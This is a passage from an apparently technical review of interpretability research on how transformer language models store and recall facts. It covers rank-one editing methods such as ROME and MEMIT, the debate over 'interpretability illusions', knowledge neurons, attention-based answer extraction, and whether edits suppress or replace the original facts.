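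They found the same pattern for facts in GPT-2 XL. Patching one direction in an MLP module could make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, but the effect disappeared when they removed the direction's disconnected part. Replacing the module's whole activation had a negligible effect.

### The link to rank-one edits

A rank-one edit resembles these patches. For neuron activity $k$, ROME adds the fixed vector $\Lambda$ to the module's output, scaled by $C^{-1}k_* \cdot k$. Makelov and colleagues compared this edit with an intervention that leaves the weights alone and changes the activity from $k$ to $k - (v \cdot k)v$, where $v$ can now have any length. This adds $-(v \cdot k)Wv$ to the output. They chose $v$ so that $Wv$ points in the same direction as $\Lambda$. Adding a disconnected part to $v$ changes $v \cdot k$ but not $Wv$, so they could use that part to match how much of $\Lambda$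 ROME adds for different inputs.

In layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL, the two interventions raised the probability of the new object by very similar amounts and disturbed the layer's overall output to a very similar degree. Without the disconnected part of $v$, every rewrite score fell below 0.001. Meng and colleagues edited layer 18, just below this range, so the comparison doesn't show that their edits worked this way. The study also didn't test whether answers to related facts changed as they should.

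An edit can therefore make a layer turn neuron activity that had no effect on the old matrix's output into an output that the layer doesn't normally produce. For this to work, the activity has to identify the subject, and the new output has to affect later layers. Both conditions can hold in any MLP module between the place where the model processes "Space Needle" and the place where it uses the result. Makelov and colleagues accept that this isn't a fault in the edit, whose purpose is to change the model, but they object to inferring that the edited layer stored the fact.

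### A dispute over the word "illusion"

Makelov and colleagues call the effect an "interpretability illusion". Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject that name in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. Some of them had developed the training method that Makelov and colleagues used to find their directions.

Their first objection is that the test for an illusion also rejects a direction that Makelov and colleagues consider genuine. In the toy network, the third unit carries the signal, but its direction also has a disconnected part. When Wu and colleagues removed the disconnected part and patched from input 5 into input 1, the output was only 1.8, because they left the remaining vector at its reduced length. Rescaling that vector to length 1 gives the full output of 5, but so does rescaling what remains of the supposedly illusory direction. The test therefore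 fails to separate the two directions in this network, with or without rescaling. This is partly because the network has a single output, which only one direction of hidden activity can affect. Makelov and colleagues themselves describe the distinction in the toy example as artificial and show that it changes if one rotates the hidden units.

The second objection is that, on the name task, the MLP patch changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which Wu and colleagues interpret as a failure to find any relevant structure. They note that a large relative fall in logit difference can be trivial. If the probability of the right name drops from 50.5% to 50.25%, the logit difference falls by half. However, GPT-2 small's average logit difference on this task was about 3.5, or odds of roughly 33 to 1 in favour of the right name. A 46.7% reduction from that level would leave odds of about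 6 to 1, which is a large shift even though the answer stays the same.

They also criticize the experiment on facts, because Makelov and colleagues fitted each direction to a single pair of facts and didn't test it on others. With only one pair to fit, training could find many directions that simply make the model return the second fact's answer. This is a good reason not to treat such a direction as part of the model's normal computation. But the criticism doesn't weaken the comparison with ROME, which also fits its vector to one fact. If anything, it supports the case against inferring storage from a successful edit, since it implies that such success is easy to get.

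The two groups agree on more than their papers' titles suggest. Wu and colleagues reproduced the main result for the name task: intervening in the residual stream changed 70% of answers, and intervening in the MLP module changed 4%. They also expect directions with a large disconnected part to be common. They regard such directions as facts about the network's geometry that an interpretability method should be able to discover, while Makelov and colleagues see them as misleading explanations. Makelov and colleagues concede that they have no definition of the true explanation, and that the module could contain two real signals that cancel out. They consider such cancellation unlikely, partly because the effect persists with random weights. On either view, a successful intervention does not show that training stored a fact in the module.

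### Edits of grammar, converses and synonyms

Niu and colleagues applied Dai and colleagues' method for finding knowledge neurons to grammar. They looked in BERT for neurons responsible for matching "this", "that", "these" and "those" to a noun. Across 283 pairs of determiner and noun, the method identified the same neuron for every pair with "these" or "those". It identified another neuron for 93% of pairs with "this" and 75% of pairs with "that".

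Grammatical number therefore counts as localized in two neurons by the standard applied to facts. Switching off the plural neuron made other plural words, such as "several", less likely. It did the same to "scattered", which isn't grammatically plural but usually comes before plural nouns, so the neuron seems to respond partly to which words occur together. Yet switching off these neurons overturned at most 5.2% of the model's choices between the right and wrong form, so although they contribute to the decision, the rest of the model can usually make it without them.

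ROME is stronger, and it also works on grammar. Niu and colleagues used it to make GPT-2 XL continue "The authors near the taxi drivers" with "is" instead of "are". The edited model also wrote "is" after "The authors near the dancers", but it still used a plural verb for "the pilots". Before the edit, the model presumably chose "are" by a general rule about plural subjects, not by looking up an entry for "the authors". The edit left that rule in place and created an exception for one subject. The researchers also ran causal tracing on grammatical patterns and found no clear distinction between an early and a late site. ROME can evidently override an answer even when there is little reason to think the edited layer stored it. This is a single example, not a measured success rate, but it is what we would expect from the algebra of the edit.

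Niu and colleagues then tested whether a factual edit carries over to the converse of a fact and to synonyms. After an edit to change the capital of Canada to Rome, GPT-2 XL completed "The capital of Canada is" with "Rome", but it still completed "Rome is the capital of" with "Italy". After an edit that made it recommend a lawyer for a toothache, it still recommended a dentist for "tooth pain".

They repeated the tests on larger sets of facts in GPT-2 XL and Llama 2 7B, a 2023 model. In one set, they changed a person's field of work, for example from philosophy to linguistics, and checked whether the model then called the person a linguist. ROME succeeded on 96% to 100% of the edited prompts, but its scores for converses and synonyms were much lower.

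These failures show that ROME writes something narrower than a fact, but they are weaker evidence about where the original fact is stored. ROME builds its key from the subject's last token, so an edit keyed to "toothache" is unlikely to change the model's answers about "tooth pain" unless the model represents the two similarly at that layer. A model that stored a separate entry for each name would also fail the test, even if those entries were in the MLP weights.

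### Edits that generalize and stay specific

The best defence of the original inference is that Meng and colleagues required an edit to work on paraphrases as well as on the edited prompt, and to leave other subjects unchanged, which is much harder. When they fine-tuned GPT-J, every edit succeeded on its own prompt, but the model got nearly 90% of the prompts about neighbouring subjects wrong. If edits that pass all three tests are common at the traced site and rare elsewhere, passing them could have a likelihood ratio well above 1.03.

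The sweep over layers and tokens in GPT-2 XL supports this defence on average, since ROME did best in the middle layers at the subject's last token. The GPT-J results support it for generalization but not for specificity. The choice of layer explained 27.9% of the variance in ROME's paraphrase scores, which measure generalization, but only 1.1% of the variance in its neighborhood scores, which measure specificity. Specificity varied far more from fact to fact than from layer to layer, probably because it comes from ROME's key, which can distinguish one subject from another in many layers. Fine-tuning may therefore have failed more because of the method than the site.

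Edits generalize better in the middle layers, which can also be explained without storage. An edit in a very low layer may come before the model has combined "Space" and "Needle" into a stable representation of the tower. An edit in a very high layer may come too late for attention to carry the new answer to the end of the prompt. Middle layers avoid both problems, so they would be good places for an edit even if they only passed information along.

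The experiments with truthfulness and dormant pathways don't settle the matter, because neither measured paraphrases and neighbouring subjects together. Guo and colleagues' multiple-choice questions did distinguish between sites that looked equally good on the edited prompts, so harder tests can make an edit more informative. To estimate how much more informative, researchers would need to know how often the same edit passes every test at each site. They can't work that out from separate averages for paraphrases and neighbours.

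## How do models recall facts that nobody has edited?

A successful edit reveals little about how the model recalled the fact beforehand, so researchers who study ordinary recall leave the weights unchanged and examine how the network produces a correct answer. They block connections, remove the outputs of layers or translate internal states into words. These methods share some of the weaknesses of causal tracing.

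### Enriching the subject, then extracting the answer

*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) divides recall into three steps. In the Space Needle example, early MLP modules first add many properties of the tower to the residual stream at "Needle". Information about the relation then reaches the last token of the prompt. Finally, attention heads in the upper layers use the relation to pick out "Seattle" from the residual stream at "Needle" and write it at the last token.

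They tested this account on GPT-2 XL (2019) and GPT-J (2021), with about 1,200 CounterFact prompts that each model completed correctly. They first looked for the layers at which information reaches the last token. An attention head gives each earlier token a score and turns the scores into weights:

$$\text{weight}_{r \to c} = \frac{e^{s_{rc}}}{\sum_{j \le r} e^{s_{rj}}}$$

Here $s_{rc}$ is the attention score from token $r$ to token $c$. Setting it to $-\infty$ makes the attention weight zero, so no information passes from $c$ to $r$ in that layer. The researchers blocked these connections in nine consecutive layers of GPT-2 XL and five of GPT-J.

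Blocking the last token's access to the subject lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60%, with the largest drops in the middle-to-upper layers. Blocking its access to the other words lowered the probability by 35% to 45%, in earlier layers. Information about the relation therefore reaches the last token before information about the subject. The order was the same in prompts that mention the relation before the subject. Neither block removed the answer completely, and Geva and colleagues note that information may already have moved between tokens in layers below the blocked ones.

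To see what the subject's state contains, they converted it into a ranking of words, using the same step that turns the model's final state into a prediction. For "Iron Man", the words "Marvel", "Ultron" and "Stark" were near the top of the ranking at layer 40 of GPT-2 XL. They also calculated an attributes rate, which is the share of the top 50 tokens that occur in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, leaving out common words. At the subject's last token, this rate rose through the layers to almost 50%. The average of the subject's initial embeddings had a rate of only 4.1% in GPT-2 XL and 11.5% in GPT-J, so most of the information must come from later components.

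Setting ten consecutive early MLP modules to zero at the subject's last token cut the attributes rate in layer 40 by about 88%. Doing the same to attention cut it by less than 30%. This supports the view that MLP modules supply the subject's properties, but it doesn't show which MLP modules hold them. Removing the early modules would lower the rate just as much if they only recognized the name and later modules looked up the properties. The result also varies between models, since removing early attention greatly lowered a similar measure in some of the newer models that Choe and colleagues tested in 2025.

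For the last step, the researchers checked whether the output of any attention layer at the last token, translated into words, had the model's final answer at the top. They called this an extraction event. It happened in 68.2% of GPT-2 XL's prompts, compared with 31.3% for MLP modules at the same token. Blocking attention made it rarer:

| What the last token can read | Prompts with extraction by attention |
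|---|---|
| All tokens | 68.2% |
| Everything except the subject | 30.2% |
| The subject only | 31.5% |
| The subject's last token and itself | 44.4% |

Extraction also depends on enrichment. When the researchers fed the attention layers the subject's representation from an early layer, the extraction rate fell by up to half.

Attention heads must promote one property over many others, rather than just copy the strongest one in the subject's own state. In extraction events, the correct answer ranks first in the attention output by definition, but it ranked about 1,000th on average in the subject's state. A few very low rankings could account for much of that average.

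Geva and colleagues also looked for facts in the weights of the attention heads. From each head's weights, they calculated how strongly each possible input token promotes each possible output token. In 30.2% of GPT-2 XL's extraction events and 39.3% of GPT-J's, the correct answer was among the ten output tokens that at least one head promotes most strongly for one of the subject's tokens. In GPT-2 XL, these links between subject and answer were spread over 150 heads, mostly in layers 24 to 45.

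This is more direct evidence about storage than most tracing results, because it concerns weights instead of activations. It suggests that part of the link between the Space Needle and Seattle could be stored in attention. But the calculation uses raw token embeddings, whereas the head normally receives a subject that many layers have already processed, so the head might respond differently when the model runs. The calculation also can't show whether a head holds a separate entry for the subject or a more general mapping that includes it.

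### Several contributions to one answer

Geva and colleagues describe the last step almost as a query, in which the relation selects one property of the subject. In *Summing Up the Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024) found that the answer instead comes from several contributions combined, many of which don't identify it on their own. They worked mainly with Pythia 2.8B, a 2023 model.

They used direct logit attribution, which relies on the fact that the residual stream is a sum. If $c_1, c_2, \ldots$ are the outputs that the model's components add at the last token, and $u_o$ is the vector that turns the final state into a score for answer $o$, then apart from a scaling factor

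$$\mathrm{logit}(o) \approx \sum_i u_o \cdot c_i$$

Each term is one component's direct contribution to that answer. An attention head's output is a weighted sum over the tokens it reads, so the researchers could also measure separately what a head takes from the subject and what it takes from the relation. They found four kinds of contribution.

- Subject heads read mostly from the subject and promote its properties. One of them promotes "basketball" for Michael Jordan even when the prompt asks for his country.
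- Relation heads read mostly from the relation and promote answers of the right type, such as many different countries, without favouring the correct one.
- Mixed heads do both.
- MLP modules at the last token also promote answers of the right type without favouring the correct one.

The researchers classified a head as a subject head or a relation head if its average contribution from one source was more than ten times that from the other.

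An example with invented scores shows how such contributions can produce a clear answer. Suppose only three words could complete "The Space Needle is in downtown".

| | Seattle | tower | Paris | Probability of "Seattle" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the subject | 2 | 2 | 0 | 47% |
| From the relation | 2 | 0 | 2 | 47% |
| Sum | 4 | 2 | 2 | 79% |

The subject promotes both "Seattle" and "tower", and the relation promotes both "Seattle" and "Paris", so neither alone can single out "Seattle". Their sum favours "Seattle" because it is the only word that both promote.

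Causal tracing can find where the subject matters but miss components that contribute a large part of the correct answer's score. The method adds noise only to the subject, so the corrupted run still includes everything the relation contributes by itself. The total effect therefore measures only what the subject adds to that.

Direct logit attribution counts only what components write at the last token, so it can't measure how much an MLP module at "Needle" contributes by enriching the subject for a head to read later. The dataset was also small and handwritten, and the researchers counted the model as correct on a prompt if the answer was among its ten most likely tokens. They found similar mechanisms in brief checks of GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and other Pythia models, but preliminary results suggested that relation heads depend more on the subject in larger models.

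Chughtai and colleagues connect their findings to the reversal curse, in which a model trained on "A is B" often can't complete "B is A". The path they describe starts with an enriched subject and ends with a head that outputs the object, and nothing in it would help the model go from object to subject. They call this evidence indirect and suggestive. If the connection is right, natural recall is one-directional, like the edits that Niu and colleagues criticized. In that case, an edit's failure to carry over to the converse is weak evidence that it missed the place where training stored the fact.

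### Looking up a sport neuron by neuron

Neither account explains how early MLP modules turn a name into a set of properties. Researchers at Google DeepMind studied this in *Fact Finding* (2023), a series of posts on how Pythia 2.8B recalls which sport an athlete plays. They chose athletes whose names consist of two tokens and reduced the relevant part of the model to a much simpler one. Attention in the first two layers brings the first name to the surname's position, where the model adds the two. MLP modules 2 to 6 then process the sum, and a linear readout distinguishes baseball, basketball and American football. On a filtered set of athletes, this reduced model gave the right sport 86% of the time.

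The lookup has to be non-linear. Let $m$, $j$, $t$ and $d$ be the vectors for "Michael", "Jordan", "Tim" and "Duncan", and let $w$ be the input weights of a neuron. Then

$$w \cdot (m + j) + w \cdot (t + d) = w \cdot (m + d) + w \cdot (t + j)$$

If the input to a neuron that reads the raw names exceeds some threshold for both Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan, it must also exceed that threshold for Michael Duncan or Tim Jordan. Such a neuron therefore can't respond to every basketball player without also responding to some people who don't play.

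The simplest solution would be a set of neurons that each detect a combination of names. For example, a neuron that computes $\max(0, \text{Michael} + \text{Jordan} - 1)$, where each name counts as 1 if present and 0 if absent, is active only when both are present. Each neuron would then map the name directly to the facts the model has learned about that person. Google DeepMind's researchers tested three predictions of this hypothesis, and all three failed.

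The first prediction was that the five MLP modules work in parallel, so none needs the output of another. The researchers cut the paths between pairs of modules by replacing what one passed to the other with an average value. Performance fell, especially when they cut paths from module 2.

The second prediction was that the same neurons support every fact about a person. The researchers removed neurons one at a time and measured the effect on nine facts about Michael Jordan. A neuron's effect on one fact barely predicted its effect on another. The effects were moderately correlated for only one pair of facts, the year he entered the NBA draft and a year he played in the Olympics. The test covered only one athlete, and the effect of removing one neuron can be hard to interpret if others compensate.

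The third prediction was that the neurons with a direct effect on the answer combine the names themselves. For a neuron's average activity $E$, the researchers calculated

$$E(A, B) - E(\text{not } A, B) - E(A, \text{not } B) + E(\text{not } A, \text{not } B)$$

where $A$ means that the first name is "Michael" and $B$ that the surname is "Jordan". The result is zero if the neuron merely adds the two names, and positive if it responds specially to the combination. In the median case, only about 23% of this special response arose in the neuron itself. The rest was already present in its input, so earlier modules had done much of the combining.

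They then considered a two-stage process called hash and lookup. Early modules would scramble each name into a distinctive code that contains no information about the sport, and later modules would map the codes to sports. The strict form of this hypothesis was also false. A probe could recover some information about the sport from the early layers, and its accuracy rose fairly smoothly across layers, with the clearest jump between layers 4 and 5. The MLP modules also gave stronger outputs for known names than for unknown ones, which wouldn't happen if the scrambling didn't depend on the training data. A weaker version remains possible, since the modules did break up much of the additive structure of the names.

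Some of the lookup did pass through a single recognizable neuron in layer 5, which was more active for a baseball player than for another athlete in about 89% of random pairs. Replacing its activity with an average value raised the model's error on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284. But this neuron represents a sport, not a person, and part of its effect is to strengthen baseball information already in the stream. It also responded to apparently unrelated text, such as the word "External" in "External links".

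The researchers concluded that they had mostly failed to reverse-engineer the lookup. Their failure doesn't show that no simple explanation exists, and they studied only one kind of fact. Their positive results are still relevant to the 2022 hypothesis. The idea that early MLP modules turn a name into properties fits it well. The evidence that these modules build on one another's outputs fits less well with the conjecture that a fact could equally well be stored in any one of several layers. However, that conjecture concerned middle layers, and Pythia's lookup happened in layers 2 to 6 of 32.

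### Neurons that change with the question

The neuron-level view has a further problem if different wordings of a question depend on different neurons. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Localization*, tested whether the knowledge neurons of Dai and colleagues belong to a fact or to a particular way of asking for it. They identified the neurons for several wordings of each fact and calculated a consistency score:

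$$\mathrm{CS} = \frac{\text{number of neurons found for more than one wording}}{\text{number of neurons found for any wording}}$$

Suppose one wording picks out neurons 1, 2 and 3, a second picks out 1, 4 and 5, and a third picks out 6, 7 and 8. Only neuron 1 appears more than once, so the score is 1/8, or 0.125. If the same few neurons held the fact in every wording, the score would be close to 1.

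Chen and colleagues used three methods of finding the neurons and classed a fact as inconsistent if its score fell below a fixed threshold. All three methods classed 42% of facts as inconsistent in GPT-2, 55% in Llama 2 7B (2023) and 77% in Llama 3 8B (2024). A different way of setting the threshold gave 53%, 70% and 70%, so the scores are more informative than the percentages. Even the facts classed as consistent in Llama 3 8B had scores averaging only 0.16 to 0.19 under the fixed threshold.

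Errors in finding the neurons could also lower the scores. Three methods agreed, but this is limited reassurance because all three are variants of the technique that Dai and colleagues used. Chen and colleagues therefore also suppressed and strengthened the neurons directly. For inconsistent facts, the neurons identified for a given wording strongly affected the answer to that wording, while those identified for other wordings affected it much less. The difference was smaller for consistent facts.

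Chen and colleagues then suppressed the strongest attention scores in a prompt. That prompt's knowledge neurons became less active, other neurons changed little, and the correct answer became less probable. They conclude that attention selects which neurons express a fact and doesn't store facts itself. They call their overall view query localization, because the neurons depend on the query as well as the fact.

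The experiment shows that these neurons depend on information from attention, but it doesn't show that attention only selects. Any neuron that responds to the subject and relation together will become less active if attention stops delivering them. The result also doesn't rule out the links between subjects and answers that Geva and colleagues found in the weights of attention heads.

Query localization is a stronger challenge to Dai and colleagues than to Meng and colleagues. Words that come after "Space Needle" can't affect the neurons at "Needle". If two wordings differ only in those later words but activate different neurons, those neurons must act at later tokens, after the model has started to process the relation. So the model can enrich the subject in the same way for every question while the later steps differ. But a search for the neurons that produce an answer will often find a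 set that works for only one wording.

### Recall inside a two-step question

Researchers can also study natural recall with questions that chain two facts, because the model doesn't have to output the answer to the first part. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) examines how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The model could first recall that Dallas is in Texas and then that the capital of Texas is Austin, or it could have learned a direct link from the whole phrase to "Austin".

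The researchers used a method from a companion paper, *Circuit Tracing* (2025). They trained a replacement model that imitates the MLP modules with 30 million features, only a few of which are active at a time. Many of the features correspond to recognizable concepts, such as Texas. An attribution graph then shows how strongly the active features influence one another and the answer on a particular prompt. The researchers grouped related features by hand and simplified the graph. For the Dallas prompt, Dallas features activated Texas features, which combined with features for "capital" to promote "Austin". The graph also contained a shortcut alongside this two-step path.

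A graph describes the replacement model, so the researchers checked it by intervening in Claude itself. When they inhibited the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened but the features that promote capitals in general hardly changed, and the model named the capitals of other states. Inhibiting the "capital" features left the Texas features largely unchanged.

They then replaced Texas with California in the intermediate step. They identified the features that represent California using a prompt about Oakland. When they inhibited the Texas features on the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento".

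This intervention is more informative than an edit that inserts "Paris" and makes the model output "Paris". The researchers took the California features from another prompt and didn't tune them to produce "Sacramento", so the capital had to come from whatever later computation normally turns a state into its capital. The result supports the claim that the model used Texas as an intermediate step, although a forced change can't show how much of the normal answer came from that step and how much from the shortcut. Replacing Texas with a place that isn't a US state sometimes required a stronger intervention, perhaps because such places fit less naturally into this computation.

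In *Unveiling Factual Recall Behaviors of Large Language Models through Knowledge Neurons*, Wang, Chen and colleagues reported in 2024 that models sometimes rely on shortcuts in reasoning tasks instead of using the relevant facts they have stored. Strengthening the recall of those facts improved the models' reasoning.

Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The cases they published are successes, and these capture a small fraction of what the model does. The replacement model doesn't reproduce the original exactly, and the graph includes error terms that the researchers can't interpret. Because the procedure holds earlier layers at fixed values, some intervention results are guaranteed to agree with the graph, so the researchers give most weight to effects on the model's final output.

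The method also takes the original model's attention patterns as given, so it can show what information passes from "Dallas" to a later token but not why the heads attended to "Dallas". This is a serious omission for factual recall, since Geva and colleagues attribute the extraction of the answer to attention. And because features are activations, the Dallas case establishes an intermediate step in the computation without showing which weights link Dallas to Texas.

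### What the weights could store in principle

Theory can show whether an MLP module has room for many facts and whether attention could hold them instead. Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024), in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, start with a single matrix. Let each input $x$ have a vector $e_x$ of length 1, and let $u_{f(x)}$ be the vector for its correct output. The matrix

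$$W = \sum_x u_{f(x)}\, e_x^T$$

stores all the pairs on top of one another. Applying it to one input gives

$$W e_x = u_{f(x)} + \sum_{x' \neq x} (e_{x'} \cdot e_x)\, u_{f(x')}$$

The first term is the correct output, and the rest is interference from other pairs. The interference is zero if the input vectors are all at right angles, but a space with $d$ dimensions can hold only $d$ such vectors. Random vectors in a large space overlap slightly, and the correct output can still score highest if the interference stays small. Nichani and colleagues prove that the number of pairs can then grow in proportion to $d^2$, apart from logarithmic factors, as long as each input has a different output. This is the number of weights in the matrix, or a million for $d = 1{,}000$. They also prove that the capacity of an MLP module grows roughly with its number of weights.

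In such a matrix, all the facts can share all the weights. The memory as a whole can be located, but no individual fact has weights of its own. This matches Meng and colleagues' picture of an MLP matrix as one shared memory, and it may help explain why neurons that hold a single fact have been so hard to find.

In theory, attention weights can store facts too. Nichani and colleagues constructed a one-layer transformer for an artificial task in which a subject and a relation appear among irrelevant tokens and the model has to give the matching answer. They proved that the model can answer perfectly if the number of weights in either attention or the MLP module grows roughly in proportion to the number of facts, provided that it meets some other size conditions. With 1,000 subjects and 10 relations, for example, either component could store all 10,000 facts. Even when the MLP module stores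 them, attention must be large enough to find the subject and relation.

Their MLP module also acts at the last token of the input, rather than at the subject's last token as in the 2022 hypothesis. Attention has already brought the subject and relation together there, so the module can return the one answer that fits both, which a module at "Needle" can't do. The proof shows that MLP modules are suitable for storing facts, but it gives no reason to expect them to do so at the subject's last token.

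Nichani and colleagues also analysed how a simplified attention model learns the task. It first learns which answers are common for a relation, whatever the subject, and later learns the answer for each subject. The first stage resembles the separate relation contribution that Chughtai and colleagues found in Pythia, though Nichani's analysis doesn't show that Pythia's relation heads developed this way.

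*Stuffing MLPs Full of Facts* (Dugan, Garcia and colleagues, 2025) describes how to construct MLP modules that store chosen key-value mappings, whereas other studies search for facts in trained models. A constructed module is a clean test of what an MLP can hold, because its makers know which facts they put in. Trained models might have the same capacity, but the construction does not show that they do.

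### How much of the 2022 hypothesis holds up

*Interpreting and Editing Memory in Large Transformer Language Models*, Meng's graduate thesis at MIT, describes factual recall as a "sparse, localizable computation in the MLP weights". The studies of unedited models support part of this description. The model gathers information about the subject at the subject's last token before it uses the relation. MLP modules do much of this gathering in the models that Geva and colleagues studied. Attention later carries the result to the end of the prompt. This agrees with the order of events that Meng and colleagues proposed in 2022 and considerably strengthens the mediation claim.

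The evidence on where facts are stored points only to a group of early-to-middle MLP modules that depend on one another, and attention heads may hold some of the links between subjects and answers. No study of an unedited model has shown that one middle layer, or a small set of neurons, holds a typical fact. It is therefore fair to call a stage of the computation "localizable", but hard to defend calling the lookup itself "sparse". Localized, editable computations are not the whole mechanism of recall, because attention has to select the answer and the relation contributes to it separately.

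We can also judge edited recall by comparing it with these findings. In an unedited model, the state at "Needle" contains many properties of the tower, and "Seattle" may not rank high among them until attention selects it. ROME instead optimizes a single vector to make "Paris" almost certain on the edited prompt, regardless of how much the subject's properties and the relation usually contribute to the answer. The later layers may process that vector as they would an ordinary subject's state, but the edit's success on the prompt doesn't show that they do.

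## Does an edit replace the original fact or suppress it?

An edit that makes a model say the Space Needle is in Paris may erase the model's link between the tower and Seattle, or it may add a stronger signal for "Paris" while the model still retrieves "Seattle". If edits only add a stronger signal, they suppress the original fact rather than replace it, even when the edited model passes every test on paraphrases and neighbouring subjects.

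ROME's rank-one update could suppress the original fact rather than replace it. In GPT-2 XL, the edited matrix takes the activity of 6,400 neurons as its input, and the update changes the matrix's response along only one direction in this 6,400-dimensional input space. The original fact could therefore survive in the edited matrix, in other layers, or in both.

*But is it really in Rome*, an online post written soon after MEMIT appeared, reported behaviour that raised this question. Its author edited GPT-2 to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The model wrote about Rome when the prompt named the tower, but still placed the tower in Paris when the prompt was about Paris. Another edit changed the mother tongue of the actress Danielle Darrieux from French to English, but the model still answered "French" when the prompt identified her by one of her films. These prompts don't contain the subject's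 name, so they don't produce the key that triggers the edit. The author concluded that researchers still didn't know where the model stores such knowledge, but didn't claim that the edit suppresses it. In 2023, Hase and colleagues suggested that an edit to one layer can override what other layers contribute. In 2026, Holmov and colleagues made this idea an explicit hypothesis about ROME and MEMIT.

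### One mask for many edits

If the original fact survives an edit, setting the right weights in the edited matrix to zero might bring it back. Holmov and colleagues tested this with their mask $K$, which contains a 0 or a 1 for every weight. The masked model uses the matrix $W' \odot K$, in which weights marked 0 become zero.

The researchers trained the mask to make the original object about 20 times as probable as the new one, switch off only around 10% of the weights, and keep the model's outputs close to those of the unedited model. For ROME, they trained one shared mask on 3,000 separate edits, each with its own edited matrix, then applied it to 1,700 new edits. For MEMIT, they inserted 1,000 facts at once, trained a mask on the last of the edited layers, and tested it on 1,000 other edits. The table shows the results for the new edits, in percent.

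| Method and model | Weights switched off in the masked layer | Original object more probable than the new one | Top prediction matches the unedited model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, GPT-2 XL | 10.0 | 82 | 77 |
| ROME, Llama 3.2 3B | 10.0 | 79 | 72 |
| ROME, Qwen2.5 7B | 15.3 | 68 | 66 |
| MEMIT, GPT-2 XL | 4.5 | 74 | 78 |
| MEMIT, Llama 3.2 3B | 8.8 | 78 | 65 |
| MEMIT, Qwen2.5 7B | 7.9 | 70 | 60 |

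Before masking, the original object was more probable in at most 7.2% of cases. The masked models also remained usable. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text. In GPT-2 XL, it rose from 17.8 to an average of 44.5 after a ROME edit, then fell to 25.7 with the mask. MEMIT edits barely changed perplexity, and the mask raised it slightly, to 19.0.

Neither measure of success requires the model to state the original fact. The original object can be more probable than the new one while both remain improbable. Matching the unedited model's top prediction is a stricter test of whether the old behaviour has returned, but that prediction is often a word other than the original object. Unedited GPT-2 XL gave the original objects an average probability of only 4.5%.

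The mask's training also makes the result less surprising. The researchers trained the mask to restore old answers, and the test edits came from the same ten relations as the training edits. The 1,700 test facts for ROME had only 204 different original objects, so the mask could have learned to favour common answers to these kinds of questions. When the researchers tried the ROME masks on ten other relations, the original object won in 77% of cases in GPT-2 XL but only 59% in Llama 3.2, so the Llama mask's success depended partly on the relations used in training.

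Simpler ways of removing weights provide evidence that doesn't depend on this training, because they aren't fitted to the original answers. When Holmov and colleagues set to zero the 30% of weights that ROME had changed most, both models ranked the original object above the new one in more than 90% of cases. Removing the largest weights in the edited matrix, regardless of how much ROME had changed them, also usually restored the original object, but it took more pruning, about 40% of the matrix in GPT-2 XL and 50% in Llama 3.2.

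The trained mask removes far fewer weights, but its effect is harder to interpret. Only 18% of the weights it removed were among those that ROME had changed most, so it doesn't work simply by deleting the update. It also removes weights learned in the model's original training, which can push the layer's output in a new direction as well as cancel part of the edit.

### Is later attention responsible?

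Holmov and colleagues also argue that the edited layer writes such a strong signal that attention in later layers concentrates on it, which keeps the original fact from reaching the output. They call this overattention and believe it is what makes ROME and MEMIT work.

The evidence comes from measuring how much each layer adds to an object's score. In GPT-2 XL, the edited layer's MLP module added 0.13 to the original object's score before the edit and 4.55 to the new object's score afterwards. Later attention layers also contributed much more, while later MLP modules contributed about as much as before. In Llama 3.2, the edited layer's contribution grew only modestly, and the large increase in attention layers' contributions came in layers 19 to 21. The mask removed the increases in attention layers' contributions in both models. MEMIT produced a similar pattern, with smaller changes at each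 edited layer.

Attention's contribution can grow even if the model attends no more to the edited position than before. An attention head multiplies the signal it copies from a position by its attention weight there, so a stronger signal also increases its output. Suppose a head gives "Needle" an attention weight of 0.2 and passes on the signal unchanged apart from this weighting. If the signal grows from 0.13 to 4.55, the head's contribution grows from 0.026 to 0.91 with no change in attention (ignoring the rescaling that transformers apply before each layer). A strong signal could therefore outweigh others without reducing the attention given to other tokens.

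Editing can also change attention. According to Holmov and colleagues, *Revealing and Mitigating Over-Attention in Knowledge Editing* (2025) reports excessive attention scores for edited entities and links them to edits that damage unrelated answers. It proposes restraining the affected heads during editing. The paper treats the extra attention as a source of side effects. The extra attention might also help the edit succeed, but the paper doesn't establish that it does.

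The mask can't settle the matter either, because disabling the edited layer would reveal any copy of the fact held elsewhere, regardless of what attention does. The contributions rise with the edit and fall with the mask, as they would if attention only relayed a stronger signal. A more direct test would keep the edited weights but fix the attention weights in later layers at their values in the unedited model. If the model still answered "Paris", a stronger signal would be enough to explain the edit's effect.

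The probabilities reported for Llama 3.2 are also very low. The original objects had an average probability of about 0.000025 before a ROME edit, and the new objects had about 0.0002 afterwards. A successful ROME edit normally makes the new object very likely, so the measurement may be faulty, for example because it scored the wrong form of a word. The new object did become more likely than the old one, but a probability of 0.0002 is poor evidence of a signal that dominates the output.

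In a further experiment, Holmov and colleagues kept the mask in place during ROME editing, and the success rate fell from 98% to 38%. They conclude that edits need the masked weights to succeed. The experiment does show that ROME can't easily work around the mask. But the mask was trained against ROME edits, so new edits made with the same formula were likely to fail. Testing a random mask of the same size would show how much of the drop comes from damage to the layer in general. An editing method designed to use the remaining weights might also do better than ROME.

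### Removing an edit without knowing what it was

Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, reversed edits without training anything on the old answers. They also assumed no access to the original weights or to the edited fact. Their method relies on singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces:

$$W' = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^T$$

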